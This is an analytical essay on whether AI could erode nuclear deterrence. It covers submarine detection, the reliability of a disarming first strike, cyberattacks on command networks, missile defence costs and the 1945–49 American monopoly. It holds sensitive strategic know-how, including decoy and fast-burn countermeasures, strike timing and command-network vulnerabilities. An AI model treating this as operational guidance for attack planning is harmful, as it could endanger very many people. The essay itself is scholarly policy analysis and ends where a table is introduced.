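Long and Green think the history of the Cold War shows that missile submarines are more vulnerable than many strategists have concluded. Those strategists consider a country's submarine deterrent almost invulnerable because a submarine can hide in an enormous volume of water.

The missiles on early Soviet submarines had short ranges, so the submarines had to enter the Atlantic to threaten the United States. To get there they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had laid a network of underwater microphones called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). The microphones used a layer of the ocean in which sound bends back and forth and travels hundreds of miles without losing much clarity. SOSUS gave only an approximate location, but American submarines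 and aircraft could then search that area.

American submarines sometimes followed Soviet ones for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were trailing. During some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the Belfer Center summary.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced missiles with a much longer range, so its submarines could stay in "bastions" close to home, where Soviet ships and aircraft protected them and the water was too shallow for sound to travel as far. The US Navy adapted by following submarines as they left port, towing sensitive microphones behind ships and developing temporary microphone networks that it could deploy quickly. It also reportedly tapped Soviet undersea cables, which revealed when and how the submarines patrolled. By the 1980s American naval strategy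 explicitly targeted the missile submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war (Ford and Rosenberg 2005, *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*).

Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, was confident that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet submarines at very short notice. He may well have been right, but this is a weaker claim than saying the Navy could sink them all. Long and Green argue that American intelligence was much better than most experts believed, but they take no position on whether a disarming strike would have worked.

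The Soviet case may also be a poor guide to modern submarines. Ludvik notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War evidence, which does not show how vulnerable submarines are today. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for doubting that American missile submarines in particular would survive. The objection is strongest for the quietest submarines with the longest-range missiles. Countries whose submarines are noisier or must pass through narrow straits have more reason to worry.

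### Could AI make the oceans transparent?

To find a submarine, an attacker needs a sensor close enough to detect some physical trace of it, and must then recognise that trace among everything else in the sea. AI would help most with recognition. Microphones pick up ships, whales and waves as well as submarines, and SOSUS already needed extensive computer processing to remove the noise. Better AI might notice a submarine's faint sound in a recording where analysts missed it. It could also combine weak clues from many sources.

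AI cannot recover a signal that never reaches a sensor. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look, but a submarine moving at five knots 100 metres down produces no detectable surface waves. Missile submarines do not need to travel fast, so they can usually avoid being detected this way.

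Magnetic detection illustrates the physical limits on finding submarines. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to work ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conventional sensors can detect a magnetically quiet missile submarine at a few hundred metres. A quantum sensor 1,000 times as sensitive might reach a few kilometres, and one at the theoretical limit perhaps 10 kilometres. The Earth's own field varies by far more than the signal, so the sensor would need very good noise removal to approach these ranges. AI could help remove the noise, but the signal would still weaken with the cube of the distance.

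American missile submarines can patrol about 296 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. The table shows how many sensors it would take to cover that area if they moved at 120 kilometres an hour, the speed Fetter and Sankaran assume for aerial drones. The five-kilometre row gives their results, and the other rows are calculated with the same method.

| Detection range | Fixed sensors for continuous coverage | Drones flying at all times to scan the area once a day |
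|---|---|---|
| 0.3 km (conventional magnetic sensor) | About 1 billion | About 170,000 |
| 5 km (quantum sensor that works reliably at sea) | About 3.8 million | About 10,000 |
| 10 km (theoretical limit) | About 940,000 | About 5,000 |
| 50 km (hypothetical) | About 38,000 | About 1,000 |

A country with automated factories might be able to build the ten thousand drones needed for a daily search, which is roughly the number of commercial aircraft in the air at any moment. But a submarine moving at five knots could be about 220 kilometres away by the time a drone returned the next day, anywhere in an area of 155,000 square kilometres. The attacker would therefore need to start following each submarine as soon as it was found, and few uncrewed vehicles could keep up. Fetter and Sankaran think an underwater tracker would need nuclear power to match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.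 The submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

Geography can change these numbers more than AI does. If a country's submarines stay within one million square kilometres, about 35 drones with a five-kilometre detection range could scan the whole area once a day, and about 13,000 fixed sensors could cover it continuously. But those waters would probably be near that country, where its ships and aircraft could destroy the sensors. A leader might also put sensors across a strait, which requires far fewer, and try to follow any submarines that pass through.

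Sound remains the most worrying means of detecting submarines, because it travels much farther underwater than magnetic or gravitational disturbances. Making submarines quieter shortens the range at which they can be heard, but AI that is better at picking out faint sounds extends it again. Public evidence does not show how much AI could extend that range. Based on what is known, AI is more likely to expose noisy submarines and those confined to small seas than to reveal submarines throughout the open ocean.

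### Destroying every target at once

In the earlier example of 300 targets, the chance of destroying them all was about 5 percent if each strike was 99 percent reliable, and 74 percent at 99.9 percent. For a 90 percent chance, an attacker would need each strike to be about 99.965 percent reliable, or roughly one failure in 2,850. It would have to reach this standard against every kind of force. If it had a 90 percent chance of destroying all the silos, and the same chance for the launchers, the bombers and the submarines, its chance of destroying all four forces would be about 66 percent.

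These figures again depend on failures being independent, but the same software may guide every warhead, the same satellite network may locate every launcher, and the same analysts may have misunderstood how the rival hides its weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot defences had trouble with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight, and the system needed 11 software changes before it worked properly. A flaw like that would affect a whole disarming strike, and the attacker would have no time to correct it.

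Shared errors can make complete success more likely. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the attacker's intelligence is perfect, and a 5 percent chance that it has missed a tunnel network containing 60 launchers. On average three launchers survive (0.05 × 60), the same as with 300 independent strikes that each have a 99 percent chance of success. But the chance that none survives is 95 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the independent strikes. If the attack did fail, the attacker would face 60 surviving launchers rather than a few. Extra warheads would not help, because it would not know where to send them.

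An attacker would therefore have to estimate the chance that it had made a mistake it didn't know about. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports that optimists expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly. One reason it might is that leaders would want to be nearly certain of success before attacking. Missile defences could make a few surviving weapons more tolerable, but only if they worked against those weapons.

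**The strikes must also land almost together.** After the first explosion, the rival would know that a war had begun, and any force not yet hit could launch, take off or move. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order retaliation, while missiles from nearby submarines or from orbit could reach inland targets in under ten. But not every weapon can be launched from so close. If the attacker launches its long-range missiles first so that everything lands together, the rival's satellites may detect them early. If it launches everything at once, the short-range missiles land first, and the rival learns of the attack before the long-range ones arrive.

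Submarines make the timing even harder. The attacker's own submarines would have to receive orders underwater, track their targets and attack at the right moment, perhaps in several oceans. If one lost its target an hour before the attack, the attacker would have to postpone the whole operation or go ahead with a missile submarine unaccounted for. Postponing would also be risky, because launchers move and the rival would have more time to discover the plan.

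### Attacking the command network

Disabling nuclear command and control appeals to some strategists because the attacker would not have to find the weapons. Missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines are all launched on orders from the same leaders. If those orders never arrived, the weapons might sit unused while the attacker destroyed them. A cyberattack would also avoid the wait for new factories, which delays other new weapons.

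Some historical evidence supports this idea. Long and Green cite a report that the United States once found a weakness that would have let it stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed it later. In the 1990s the Pentagon found a different kind of weakness in its own system, an electronic back door through which an outsider could have sent launch orders to American submarines.

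Nuclear states try to limit the danger of cyberattack by isolating their most important systems from the internet. This makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's computers were not connected to outside networks.

Backup communication systems also help protect nuclear forces. A government can send orders by satellite, cable, radio or aircraft, and an attacker would have to block every route at about the same time. In communications, new technology may help the defender more than the attacker. If there were 30,000 small satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be well above the horizon from any point on Earth, so losing a few hundred would not cut communications.

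Standing orders such as the British prime minister's letters, and systems such as Russia's Perimeter, limit what an attacker can achieve by cutting a rival's communications network. Cutting it might even trigger the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent. Even without standing orders, a submarine can remain at sea for weeks, so the attacker would have to keep the network down until it found the submarine.

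The hardest problem is knowing whether the attack has worked. Shortly before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled satellite modems made by the American company Viasat, hoping to disrupt Ukrainian command and control, but Ukraine still organised its defence. An attacker can therefore break equipment without stopping an army from receiving orders, and one trying to disable nuclear forces would have far less room for error.

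Silence from the rival's network would also be weak evidence that the attacker's malware had worked. Suppose the attacker gives the malware an 80 percent chance of disabling the network. If it works, the network will certainly go quiet. If it fails, there is still a 50 percent chance of silence, because the rival may have switched to a backup channel that the attacker cannot hear. After hearing nothing, the attacker should raise its estimate that the malware worked only to about 89 percent, or 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5).

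A more capable AI might find more flaws in a rival's network, but the rival could use its own AI to look for the same flaws. If the rival found malware there during a crisis, it might conclude that an attack was about to begin, even if the malware was only gathering intelligence.

Fetter and Sankaran doubt that having cyber weapons would lead a country to start a nuclear war, because nobody can test them reliably in peacetime. But they think a government that had already decided to attack might also use them to improve its chances. That use is more plausible, because an attacker that had not relied on the malware in deciding to attack would lose little if it failed.

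## Whether surviving missiles can be intercepted

If a first strike missed a few dozen warheads, the attacker would depend on missile defences to protect its cities. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on them over about 70 years. Yet no system has been shown to stop even one intercontinental missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

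Aschenbrenner's example of a successful defence, Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, is weaker evidence for missile defence than it first appears. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) points out that most of the roughly 300 weapons were slow drones and cruise missiles. Only about 120 were ballistic missiles, and half of those failed on their own. The defenders, who had advance warning from Iran, stopped perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the remaining 60 or so. Those missiles flew about 1,000 kilometres at 3 kilometres a second, whereas an intercontinental warhead covers 10,000 kilometres at more than 7 kilometres a second.

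### Boost, midcourse and terminal phases

During the **boost phase**, the first three to five minutes of flight, the missile's engines burn and produce a bright plume that satellites can see. This is the best time to hit the missile because it is still a single target carrying all its warheads and decoys. But an interceptor launched from land, sea or air usually has to start within about 500 kilometres of the point where it will meet the missile. Interceptors on ships near North Korea could reach some of its slower missiles, but not missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China, which is why supporters of boost-phase defence want to put interceptors in orbit.

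**Midcourse.** Once the engines stop, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender time for several attempts, but with no air to slow light objects, a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and hide the real warhead inside one of them. It can also explode one warhead early to interfere with the defender's radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

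Better AI might help pick out the warhead, because the current American system is poor at combining radar and infrared data. But an interceptor's infrared sensor first detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. If the balloons look the same to every sensor, AI cannot tell them apart.

In the **terminal phase**, the warhead falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. The air strips away light decoys, but only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors must therefore be based very close to the warhead's target, so each battery can protect only a small area, such as one city or military base.

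The only system now protecting the continental United States from intercontinental missiles targets them in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and it destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. The testers timed each successful test so that sunlight would make the target stand out, and as of 2021 they had never used complex decoys. In a real attack, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object. At four each, they could engage 11 objects, so one missile with a warhead and ten convincing balloons could use up all 44.

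### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of reach

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth, so it cannot stay above a missile field. When a missile takes off, most interceptors are over other countries or oceans, too far away to reach it before its engines stop. The "absentee ratio" is the total number of interceptors in the constellation divided by the number close enough to reach the missile in time.

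*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number of interceptors needed to "reliably destroy" a single North Korean Hwasong-18 at more than 1,600. The figure matches the American Physical Society's estimate, but that estimate covers only how many interceptors must be in orbit for at least one to always be within reach of the missile, not how many would ensure a hit.

The Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for only about 170 seconds. The physicists assume that satellites detect it after 30 seconds, that computers need another 15 to work out where to aim, and that the interceptor must hit it by the 165th second. That leaves the interceptor 120 seconds, in which it can travel at most 480 kilometres at 4 kilometres a second, so it has to start inside a circle of about 720,000 square kilometres. The interceptors' orbits carry them over all of the Earth between 45 degrees north and 45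 degrees south, an area of about 360 million square kilometres. On average, about one in 500 is inside the circle. The full estimate of how many interceptors are needed is higher than 500 because interceptors take time to accelerate, and because one has to be in reach at every moment, not just on average.

| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
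|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel, burns for 289 seconds) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Most of the assumptions behind these numbers favour the defender: every interceptor works, North Korea uses no countermeasures, and the system is not designed to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the continental United States. But the numbers are also based on orbits that are not concentrated near North Korea's latitude, and concentrating them there might halve the number of interceptors needed.

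The table also shows that a government could save thousands of interceptors by letting a computer decide when to fire instead of waiting 30 seconds for a person to decide, but the computer might then attack a peaceful space launch. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) raises this problem and estimates how many interceptors would be needed against larger arsenals. Against China's silo fields, it finds that the United States would need at least several thousand under the most optimistic assumptions, and tens of thousands under less optimistic ones. Faster interceptors would reduce the number, but they need much heavier rockets. In the paper's calculations, the smallest constellation, with interceptors that reach 8 kilometres a second, is also the most expensive.

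Lasers would avoid the time an interceptor takes to reach its target. But the physicists estimate that destroying a solid-fuel missile from 300 kilometres away would require a laser of about 3 megawatts, 50 times as powerful as the 60-kilowatt lasers on some American destroyers. They do not expect such a weapon to be feasible within 15 years, though they do not consider an intelligence explosion, which might speed up laser research.

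A first strike could make interception easier or harder, depending on which weapons survived. A few mobile launchers scattered across a continent might fire at different times, as orders reached them, which strategists call a ragged retaliation. Because the interceptors keep moving, within about 200 seconds new ones replace those already used. A constellation built to stop one missile could therefore try to stop a series of them if they were launched far enough apart in time.

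A surviving submarine would be much harder to defend against, because it could fire all its missiles from one place within minutes. A Russian submarine might launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. If the missiles burned as quickly as the Hwasong-18, the same method would require 25,600 interceptors, and more if the submarine was too far north for the orbits in this example. Submarines are also among the hardest weapons to find, so they may well be the ones that survive.

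### The price of one more missile

In Pimpale's example of the cost-exchange ratio, the defender spends $10 million on an interceptor for each $1 million missile, unless AI makes interceptors much cheaper. He thinks the star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, could get cheaper. It can cost more than $100,000, even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price includes research and testing spread over few sales. His forecast doesn't require better robots, which could lower costs further. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) offers some support for this focus on design and manufacturing, since cheaper rockets alone would not make the system cheap.

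But the tenfold saving he predicts would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and reversing the ratio would take more. The $100,000 interceptor in his example would require a hundredfold saving. Even that might not be enough in midcourse. If each missile released one warhead and nine convincing decoys, and the defender fired two interceptors at each object, it would spend $2 million on 20 interceptors to stop a $1 million missile.

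The cost ratio for orbiting interceptors starts out much worse. The American Physical Society estimates that North Korea could add one missile to a salvo for about $20 million, and that the United States would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to counter it. That estimate uses old prices for satellites and launches. The physicists think commercial methods might reduce the U.S. cost by a factor of ten or more. If AI then reduced it by another factor of ten, the United States would still have to spend about $10 for every $1 North Korea spent.

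**A first strike changes this calculation.** If it destroys 95 percent of the rival's missiles, the rival has to build 20 more for one more to survive. At $20 million each, that costs $400 million. If interceptors cost ten times as much as the missile they have to stop, the defender would spend $200 million to intercept the survivor, although it would also need weapons to destroy the other 19. So a missile defence that is far too expensive by itself might be affordable as part of a disarming strike.

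The main objection to Pimpale's argument is that AI could lower the rival's costs too. If AI also made the rival's missiles ten times cheaper, the rival could add a surviving missile for $40 million, and the leader would again be spending five times as much. The argument therefore works only if the rival can't use similar AI. With a lead of about seven months, the United States would still be building the system when China began to cut its costs. Russia would find it harder to cut costs because its AI industry is weak.

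### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a much larger missile defence. In January 2025 Trump ordered what became Golden Dome, a system of interceptors and sensors on land, at sea and in space. The order covered attacks by any country, including Russia and China. That May he announced $25 billion in initial funding and promised to end the missile threat "forever", as Moric (2025) reports in *Dome of Delusion*.

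The programme's first goal is much narrower. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants the first stage to deter a limited attack by a country such as North Korea, or a strike meant to kill America's leaders. This stage is due in 2028 and will mostly connect and improve equipment the Pentagon already owns. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

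Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for American lawmakers, puts the cost of a system that fully meets Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimates cover different periods and systems of different scope, so both could be right. But the CBO expects the orbiting interceptors alone to cost more than $700 billion, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome" al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Stein and colleagues expect satellites in such low orbits to last about five years, so the United States would have to keep paying to replace about a fifth of them every year.

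No country has deployed interceptors in orbit. In April 2026 the US Space Force hired 12 companies to develop prototypes, beginning with software and propulsion systems. Adevărul reports that after the first round, the Pentagon dropped Firefly Aerospace and Booz Allen Hamilton from the work on launching interceptors from orbit, and dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the work on software to coordinate them. Firefly is one of the two companies whose accounts Pimpale used to estimate how much AI could save. Booz Allen had proposed 2,000 small satellites for about $25 billion, but the analyst David Wright concluded that its interceptors were far too light to be realistic.

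Existing ground and sea systems have more of a track record. In 2020 an interceptor fired from a ship near Hawaii destroyed a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, though under highly favourable conditions. That makes a limited defence against North Korea more plausible than a shield against Russia or China, but North Korea's arsenal is growing too. The Korea Daily's *North Korea could possess 50 ICBMs by 2035, U.S. intelligence warns* reports that American intelligence expects the country to have about 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035, up from fewer than ten in 2025.

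A lack of funding may end Golden Dome before physical limits do. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026, and Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported in August that the programme had committed 90 percent of its funding. Trump asked for another $18 billion. Guetlein, the programme's head, warned that it would probably end without more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. He has also said he won't go ahead with orbiting interceptors unless they are affordable. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned the programme's cost and whether the country needs it.

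### Combining a first strike with missile defence

Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, slightly fewer than China has now, and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, leaving 30. If the side that struck first has a 90 percent chance of intercepting each one, three get through on average, and the chance that none does is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. The table gives the results for higher and lower success rates.

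| Warheads destroyed by the first strike | Warheads left | Chance of intercepting each | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 30 | 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 30 | 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 6 | 90% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 99% | 6 | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

If 30 warheads survived, the defender would need about a 99.65 percent chance of stopping each one, or roughly one miss in 285, to have a 90 percent chance of losing no cities.

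The present American system falls far short of this. Judging by its test record, one interceptor has about a 55 percent chance of success. If the defender fired four at each warhead and their failures were independent, it would stop about 96 percent of the warheads. Against 30 warheads, this would take 120 interceptors, almost three times as many as the United States has, and the chance of stopping every warhead would still be only about 28 percent. These figures also assume that the rival uses no decoys.

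Supporters of missile defence want several layers, so that a later one can catch what an earlier one misses. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* traces this idea to Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s. Three independent layers that each stop 60 percent of warheads would together stop about 94 percent. But layers often share weaknesses. A balloon that fools the interceptors in Alaska could also fool those on ships, because both work in midcourse. If the rival's decoys had a 10 percent chance of fooling every layer, the leader would face the same chance of all 30 warheads arriving.

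How the surviving warheads are distributed among missiles also matters. If the 30 warheads were on five missiles, and the defender had a 90 percent chance of destroying each missile before it released its warheads, the chance that none got through would be 59 percent. That is a strong argument for boost-phase defence. But the five missiles might all be on one submarine, and the interceptors would then have to reach all of them at nearly the same time.

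If the rival launched on warning, a defence with enough interceptors for 30 warheads could face nearly all 600.

### Ways around a missile defence

A missile defence protects cities from a nuclear attack only if it is nearly perfect, but rivals start responding as soon as they expect a defence. The American Physical Society suggests that China may be building hundreds of new silos partly because it expects one.

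**More warheads.** If the rival in the example doubled its arsenal to 1,200 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 60, and six would get through on average. The rival could also add cheap missiles with no warheads to draw interceptors away. On some missiles, it could fit each warhead with its own small rocket, so that an interceptor arriving after the warheads separated could destroy only one. Russia tested such an arrangement in 2017.

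If a missile burns for 100 seconds instead of 170, orbiting interceptors that leave 30 seconds after launch have 70 seconds to reach it before it burns out, instead of 140. They can travel only half as far and cover a quarter of the area, so the defender needs about four times as many. The physicist Richard Garwin calculated in 1990 that the faster-burning missile would be only about 5 percent heavier. Shortening the burn is much cheaper than quadrupling the number of interceptors, and it doesn't require advanced AI.

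**Attacks on the defence.** The rival can destroy satellites or blind their sensors with lasers, and could start before the constellation is complete. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched rockets would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. The anti-satellite weapons Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those rockets. American officials also say Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, where one explosion could disable many satellites. An attack on the constellation would be an act of war, but a state that expected to lose its deterrent might take that risk.

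**Gliders and orbital weapons.** A hypersonic glider launches on a rocket, then separates and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, below the altitudes where most midcourse interceptors work. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China's stock of hypersonic missiles could grow from 600 to as many as 4,000 by 2035, and Russia's from 200 or 300 to 1,000, according to The Washington Times (2025). These totals are not counts of nuclear weapons that can reach the United States. The agency also projected that China could have up to 60 missiles that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit, and Russia up to 12, as Asia Business Daily reported. These could approach from the south and avoid defences that face north. Interceptors in orbit could still try to hit either kind of weapon while its rocket was burning.

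**Weapons that never enter space.** Boost-phase and midcourse interceptors can't stop low-flying cruise missiles or torpedoes that cross the ocean. Russia is developing nuclear-powered versions of both, called Burevestnik and Poseidon. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also lists stealth bombers and bombs smuggled into the enemy's country before the war. Some of these weapons would take much longer than a ballistic missile to arrive, but a threat to destroy a city can deter an attack even if the weapon would take days to get there.

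A technological leader could build defences against these weapons too, including better air defences and underwater sensors. But it would need all of them to be ready before it attacked, because its rival would need only one weapon that could get through. The Trump administration estimated early on that Golden Dome alone would take three years, which would give a rival time to build more warheads or design a faster missile.

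## Whether a leader would use its advantage, and whether it could win without attacking

A leader that could destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons might still choose not to attack, either because the remaining risk was too high or because it could get what it wanted more easily by other means. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which began with the first atomic test in July 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly.

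### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The table gives the government's count, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Combined power in megatons | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
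| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | American proposal for international control |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | Blockade ends; first Soviet test |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | |

Some other counts are higher; Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 110 weapons for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Either way, the arsenal was tiny by later standards. McNamara's staff calculated in the 1960s that 100 megatons would kill 15 percent of the Soviet population, and the whole American stockpile of 1949 totaled about four megatons.

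The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not stop Stalin from challenging the United States. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. Truman had about 50 bombs but did not attack. American and British aircraft supplied the city throughout the blockade, which Stalin lifted on 12 May 1949. Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes. Fear of the American bomb may have been one reason, but nobody can say how much it mattered.

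In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a top-secret American report dated the same day, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assessed a plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet urban areas over about 30 days if the Soviet Union started a war. They expected the bombing to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. They thought it would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control, and that most Soviet people would resent the United States more and be more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, although it would later run short of fuel.

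These conclusions assumed that every bomb reached its target, because a separate study was examining whether the bombers would get through. The prediction that the Soviet Union would not surrender was reasonable, since it had recently kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people.

Harmon and colleagues still considered the bomb extremely valuable because nothing else could damage Soviet war industry so quickly, and it would make the Allied armies' work easier. But it would have been most useful in a war that the Soviet Union had already started. Using the bomb to dominate the Soviet Union would have required a long ground war as well.

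### Calls for preventive war

Some prominent intellectuals wanted the United States to use its monopoly anyway. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, hoped the country could threaten the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy. According to the Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell*, he argued in a 1948 speech that if Soviet aggression continued, it would be morally better to go to war before the Soviet Union had the bomb than afterwards, because the West would win sooner and fewer people would die.

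Scholars disagree about whether Russell was calling for a preventive war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, says he was. Perkins (1994) distinguishes unconditional from conditional calls for war and classes Russell's as conditional. In a later exchange, Perkins said Russell's position was that the West should go to war unless the Soviets, under threat of war, agreed to international controls. David Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell made the threat to prevent a war. Blitz adds that Russell later misreported what he had said, which made it look as if he had something to hide.

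How much this distinction matters depends on how likely the threat was to work. If the Soviets had refused, the United States would have had to fight or admit it was bluffing. They had already rejected a milder offer, the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have handed its nuclear weapons to an international agency. The plan would also have required the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so the United States and its allies could have outvoted the Soviet Union.

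The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, also advocated preventive war, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book. He thought war with the Soviet Union was nearly inevitable, so waiting would only give the Soviets time to build bombs.

His argument depends on how likely a later war was. Suppose a war in 1948 would have done the West 10 units of harm, and a later war against a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would have done 100. If the early war was certain to remove the danger, starting it would have made sense only if the chance of a later war was above 10 percent. If the Soviet Union had an even chance of recovering and building a bomb anyway, the chance of a later war would have had to be above 20 percent. People who considered war almost certain would have wanted to attack in either case. The Cold War ended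 without a direct war between the superpowers, which is strong evidence that war was not almost certain, though it doesn't prove that the risk was below 20 percent.

America's allies would also have suffered much of the damage. In October 1947 Russell told an audience in Amsterdam that if Russia and America went to war, Western Europe's countries would "perish as important nations" whatever policy they followed, according to NZPA's *Russo-American War Would Bring the End of Western Europe*. A future leader with allies close to its rival would have the same problem, since the rival could retaliate against those allies with weapons that could not reach the leader.

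### Lack of means or lack of will?

The United States might have held back because it could not win without unacceptable losses, or because its leaders were unwilling to start a nuclear war even if they could win it. These explanations have different implications for a group that gained a large lead in AI.

The evidence that the United States lacked the means to disarm the Soviet Union is strong up to 1948. It did not yet have one bomb for each of the 70 areas in its war plan, and even a perfect attack would have left the Soviet army able to overrun much of Europe. If this is the main reason the United States held back, the precedent is not very reassuring, because a future leader that could disarm its rivals would be in a position Truman was never in.

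But the United States also held back after its arsenal had grown. By 1955, according to the Department of Energy, it had 2,422 nuclear weapons with nearly 700 times the explosive power of the 1949 stockpile. The Soviet Union had far fewer. This suggests that the United States held back at least partly because it lacked the will to attack, although by then the Soviet Union could have dropped atomic bombs on Western Europe in return.

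*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) lists several later American leads, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and better accuracy, all of which the Soviet Union eventually matched. In Norris's view, the United States could never take advantage of its superiority.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders during the monopoly did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. If these reasons mainly explain their restraint, a future leader might hold back too, but its restraint would depend on who was in charge and what the attack would involve.

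In the 1940s, much of the objection to an attack was that it would kill so many people. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country at the flick of a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. Public opinion might not restrain that state at all. Most of the disarming strikes that analysts discuss would be very different, since a full nuclear strike would kill millions of people even with more accurate weapons. A cyberattack on the command network would come closer to the hypothetical case, but it would be unreliable by itself.

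Restraint also has to be visible to reassure a rival. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) compares the current American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly, and thinks the Trump administration shows far less self-restraint than Truman's did. He concludes that China has a rational fear of an American attack and might act first, perhaps by taking control of the Taiwan Strait.

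### A certain victory can still be expensive

Delaney distinguishes two kinds of advantage that are often conflated in discussions of AI. A country with a decisive strategic advantage is virtually certain to achieve its aims against any rival. A country with an "overwhelming strategic advantage" can also do so with negligible losses. If the United States were certain to defeat China but expected to lose Los Angeles, it would have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one.

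Nuclear weapons can therefore deter a leader that is certain to win. A few surviving warheads might not change who won the war, but they could do more damage than victory was worth. Delaney separates what a leader can do from the losses it would accept, whereas Pimpale's definition includes willingness to attack.

A leader that attacked would risk more than nuclear retaliation. Delaney notes that a confrontation would use up resources the leader could have put into its own industrial growth, and that the leader would lose the benefits of trade with the defeated country. If AI made the leader's economy double every year, a war that set it back by one year would leave it half as large as it would otherwise have been for as long as the doubling continued. Such a leader would have a strong reason to wait, unless its rival was growing just as fast.

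### How much damage the attacker would accept

How large a lead an attacker needs depends on how much damage it is willing to accept. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and each one that arrives destroys a city. The table shows what share of the warheads three attackers with different tolerances for damage would have to destroy or intercept. The tolerances are invented for illustration.

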